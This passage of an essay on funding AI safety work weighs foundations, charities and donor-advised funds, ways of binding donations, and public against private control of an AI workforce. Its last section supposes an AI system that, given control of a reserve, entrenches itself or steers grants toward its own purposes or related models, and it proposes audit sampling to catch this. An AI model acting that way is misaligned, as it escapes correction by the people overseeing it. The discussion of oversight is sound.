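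Under Section 4943, a foundation and its insiders, such as major donors, managers and their families, may together own at most 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. If a gift takes the foundation over the limit, it normally has five years to sell the excess. A foundation created by one Anthropic founder would probably stay within the limit. One created by all seven might not, because together they direct 50.1% of the votes. This depends on how the IRS would count their special share. In any case, a foundation may keep up to 2% of a company. For Anthropic, 2% was worth about $30 billion on 23 November, and the founders have pledged roughly four times as much.

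The same section generally stops a private foundation from directly running a business unrelated to its charitable work, which would usually include renting chips to companies. Cotra's idea of a funder that rents out its chips in normal times therefore suits a public charity better. A public charity has no minimum payout and no limit on business holdings, but it usually has to raise a good part of its money from many sources, so a reserve funded by one donor may not qualify.

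A public charity owes tax on the profits of an unrelated business. Sections 511 to 513 exempt most rent from land and buildings, but not rent from equipment such as chips. If the cluster of 1,000 H100s described earlier earned $4.7 million in a good year, the charity would owe about $1 million at the federal rate of 21%. It would owe nothing in a year with a loss. The tax is modest enough that it is not a reason to reject the plan.

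A donor-advised fund has no minimum payout, so donors can easily put off spending. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who debated Berger in the Asterisk conversation, calls these funds "a scandal". The charity that sponsors the fund earns fees on whatever stays invested, so it has little reason to hurry. Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted a figure of 15–20%, but pointed out that nobody publishes the accounts of individual funds, so some may pay out nothing for a lifetime. He advises donors who use them to commit to spending 10–20% a year.

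A donor-advised fund lets the donor wait but gives them less control, because the sponsor owns the money and can refuse the donor's recommendations. Section 4966 penalises grants from the fund to individuals, and also grants to organisations that are not charities unless the sponsor supervises how they use the money. The fund therefore could not simply pay 200 independent researchers in the first week of crunch time. The limit on business holdings also applies to the fund.

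| Holder of the reserve | Minimum payout | Renting out chips | Last word on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | About 5% a year | Usually only through a minority stake in a company | Its board |
| Public charity | None | Allowed, with tax on the profit | Its board |
| Donor-advised fund | None | Usually only through a minority stake in a company | The sponsor |
| The donor personally | None | Allowed, with ordinary taxes | The donor |

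A donor could combine these forms by keeping the savings in a donor-advised fund and giving a public charity enough each year to hold contracts for chips and model access. When a drawdown begins, the fund would make one large grant to the charity, which would pay for the AI labour. The donor should agree beforehand with the fund's sponsor on a maximum number of days for making this grant.

### Binding the money to its purpose

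Donors may change their minds before crunch time. They might come to prefer another cause, or start to believe that the company that made them rich can do no wrong. The Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, is not legally binding, so donors who took it can still change their plans. The philosopher Émile Torres told Transformer that value drift had already affected leading figures in effective altruism, the movement behind the pledge.

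MacAskill and Davidson discuss a remedy in the Forethought episode. A donor could irrevocably hand control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. The constitution might, for example, restrict spending to work that reduces risks from advanced AI and bar AI companies from appointing trustees.

A foundation with a binding constitution protects the money if the donor later abandons the plan, but it also stops the donor from acting on anything they learn later. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the donor abandons the plan. After five years, the chance that the money is still available is 59%. A binding constitution raises this to 100%, but suppose there is also a 30% chance that events make its terms a poor fit and halve the good the money can do. The foundation then delivers 85% of the original value on average, compared with 59% without the constitution.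 If the yearly chance of abandoning the plan is only 3%, the donor has an 86% chance of keeping to it for five years, and binding the money gains nothing. Such a foundation is most useful to donors who doubt they will keep to their plan, or who expect heavy pressure from friends and colleagues.

A constitution written in 2026 could avoid much of the loss from inflexible terms. It should fix the purpose and specify who may not benefit, but leave the methods to the trustees. If it required the foundation to spend everything on interpretability or on H100s, a single discovery could make the foundation nearly useless. Changing the purpose could require a vote of five of the six trustees, followed by a second vote three months later. Three months would be far too long for changes to the timing of a drawdown, so an ordinary majority should decide those. The constitution also needs an end date,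 perhaps 2040, after which the trustees must give whatever is left to charities the donor has named.

The trustees can drift in their values too, and they choose their own successors. In the United States, a state's attorney general can sue a charity that departs from its purpose, but a lawsuit would probably last longer than crunch time. A faster check is to give one outside body the right to read the foundation's accounts and to publish an objection within days.

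### An unelected AI workforce

Coefficient Giving has about 180 employees. With $1 billion, an organisation of that size could run about 21,000 agents for three months at $22 an hour each, or more than 100 per employee. Nobody outside the organisation would have elected the people directing these agents, and nobody outside could remove them. Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, so people should scrutinise it rather than be grateful for it. American taxpayers also subsidise the gifts, which strengthens their claim to a say.

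Berger starts from individual freedom. He sees a billionaire's giving as broadly the same activity as a small donation, in which a person tries to improve the world as they think best, and he thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for this. He also argues that some people have no vote that could help them. His example is a malaria vaccine, which would mainly benefit people who don't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Safety work is similar, because an AI disaster in California could harm people in Kenya who have no influence over American policy.

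Berger's example justifies paying for research more easily than it justifies directing an AI workforce in an emergency. A foundation that funds a vaccine still needs regulators and health ministries before anyone receives it. But a foundation that uses AI agents to search power grid software for flaws can find thousands before any official knows about the search. It then has to decide whom to tell first and how long to keep each flaw secret. A mistake could help an attacker harm people who never agreed to the search.

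Reich accepts private giving as a way to try out solutions that governments can later adopt or reject. By this standard, a reserve is easiest to justify when it tests a method and publishes the result, and less so the closer it comes to making policy. Reich considers attempts to change public policy the most dangerous kind of giving, because a rich donor may dominate a decision that belongs to voters. A private reserve could therefore draft ten possible treaties on AI and explain its reasoning, but it shouldn't use thousands of agents to lobby for the one it prefers.

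### Private, public and mixed control

Public control would answer much of Reich's criticism, since voters can eventually remove a government. But governments have conflicts of interest too. Officials may want their country to win the race, or want the agents for military work. Berger told Smith that the US and British governments' AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He added that regulators could later hire the people it has trained.

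| Form of control | Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Trustees or the donor | Can act within days and pay for unpopular work | Nobody outside can correct a bad decision |
| Public | Ministers or an agency | Voters can remove those responsible | Slow decisions, too few experts, pressure to serve national rivalry |
| Mixed | Trustees, within limits that a public body sets | Speed, with an outside check | The public body may become a second place where decisions get stuck |

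A mixed arrangement is probably the best of these for a philanthropic reserve, provided the public body's power is narrow. Under the arrangement proposed here, trustees who own no shares in AI companies would choose the projects, and a public auditor would see all of them. The auditor could stop work that endangers other people, such as a search for flaws in somebody else's systems, but could not order the trustees to fund anything. If it did not object within two days, the work could go ahead. The trustees would publish every grant within three months, except for details that would help an attacker.

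This arrangement needs an auditor with enough technical knowledge to use those two days well. If there is no such auditor, the trustees should start with work that affects nobody without their consent, such as research on models in closed test environments, and wait for permission before touching other people's systems.

### Letting AI allocate the money

MacAskill's suggestion that an aligned AI system might one day run a foundation has some practical appeal. The $100 million programme described earlier would consist of about 19,000 small projects. Spending just 15 minutes on each funding decision would keep nine people busy for three months, with no time to think about the programme as a whole. An AI system could compare all 19,000 projects and move money every hour.

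Giving an aligned AI control of the reserve sounds to Manifund like letting AI take over. The objection is strong because anyone who could prove that a system deserved control of billions of dollars would already have solved much of the problem the reserve exists for. Without that proof, people would be giving money, chips and thousands of agents to a system whose aims they don't know. A commenter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly complained that the paper takes for granted that people can align or control a superintelligence. The paper itself, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that people can't always leave the challenges of an acceleration to future AI systems.

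The objection applies much more to an AI system that controls the reserve than to one that helps with the paperwork. If the system only ranks applications, people can ignore its advice. If it spends up to $50,000 on each project from a weekly budget of $5 million, it can waste that week's budget, but people can stop it the following Monday. If it appoints the trustees or holds the only keys to the accounts, it can keep its position even after people have lost confidence in it. Delegation should stop well before that point. The worst design would give an AI system this kind of control over an irrevocable foundation, because neither the donor nor anyone else could take the money back.

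Even a limited budget calls for precautions. A model should not decide which projects get money to test that same model or its close relatives, since it may share their blind spots or have reasons to protect them. People should also judge a random sample of its decisions without seeing its reasons. If 1% of the 19,000 grants served the model's own purposes, a sample of 400 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be about a third. The reviewers would also have to recognise the bad grants, which is hardest in the research that people understand least. People should make the funding decisions in those areas themselves, even if they fund fewer projects as a result.
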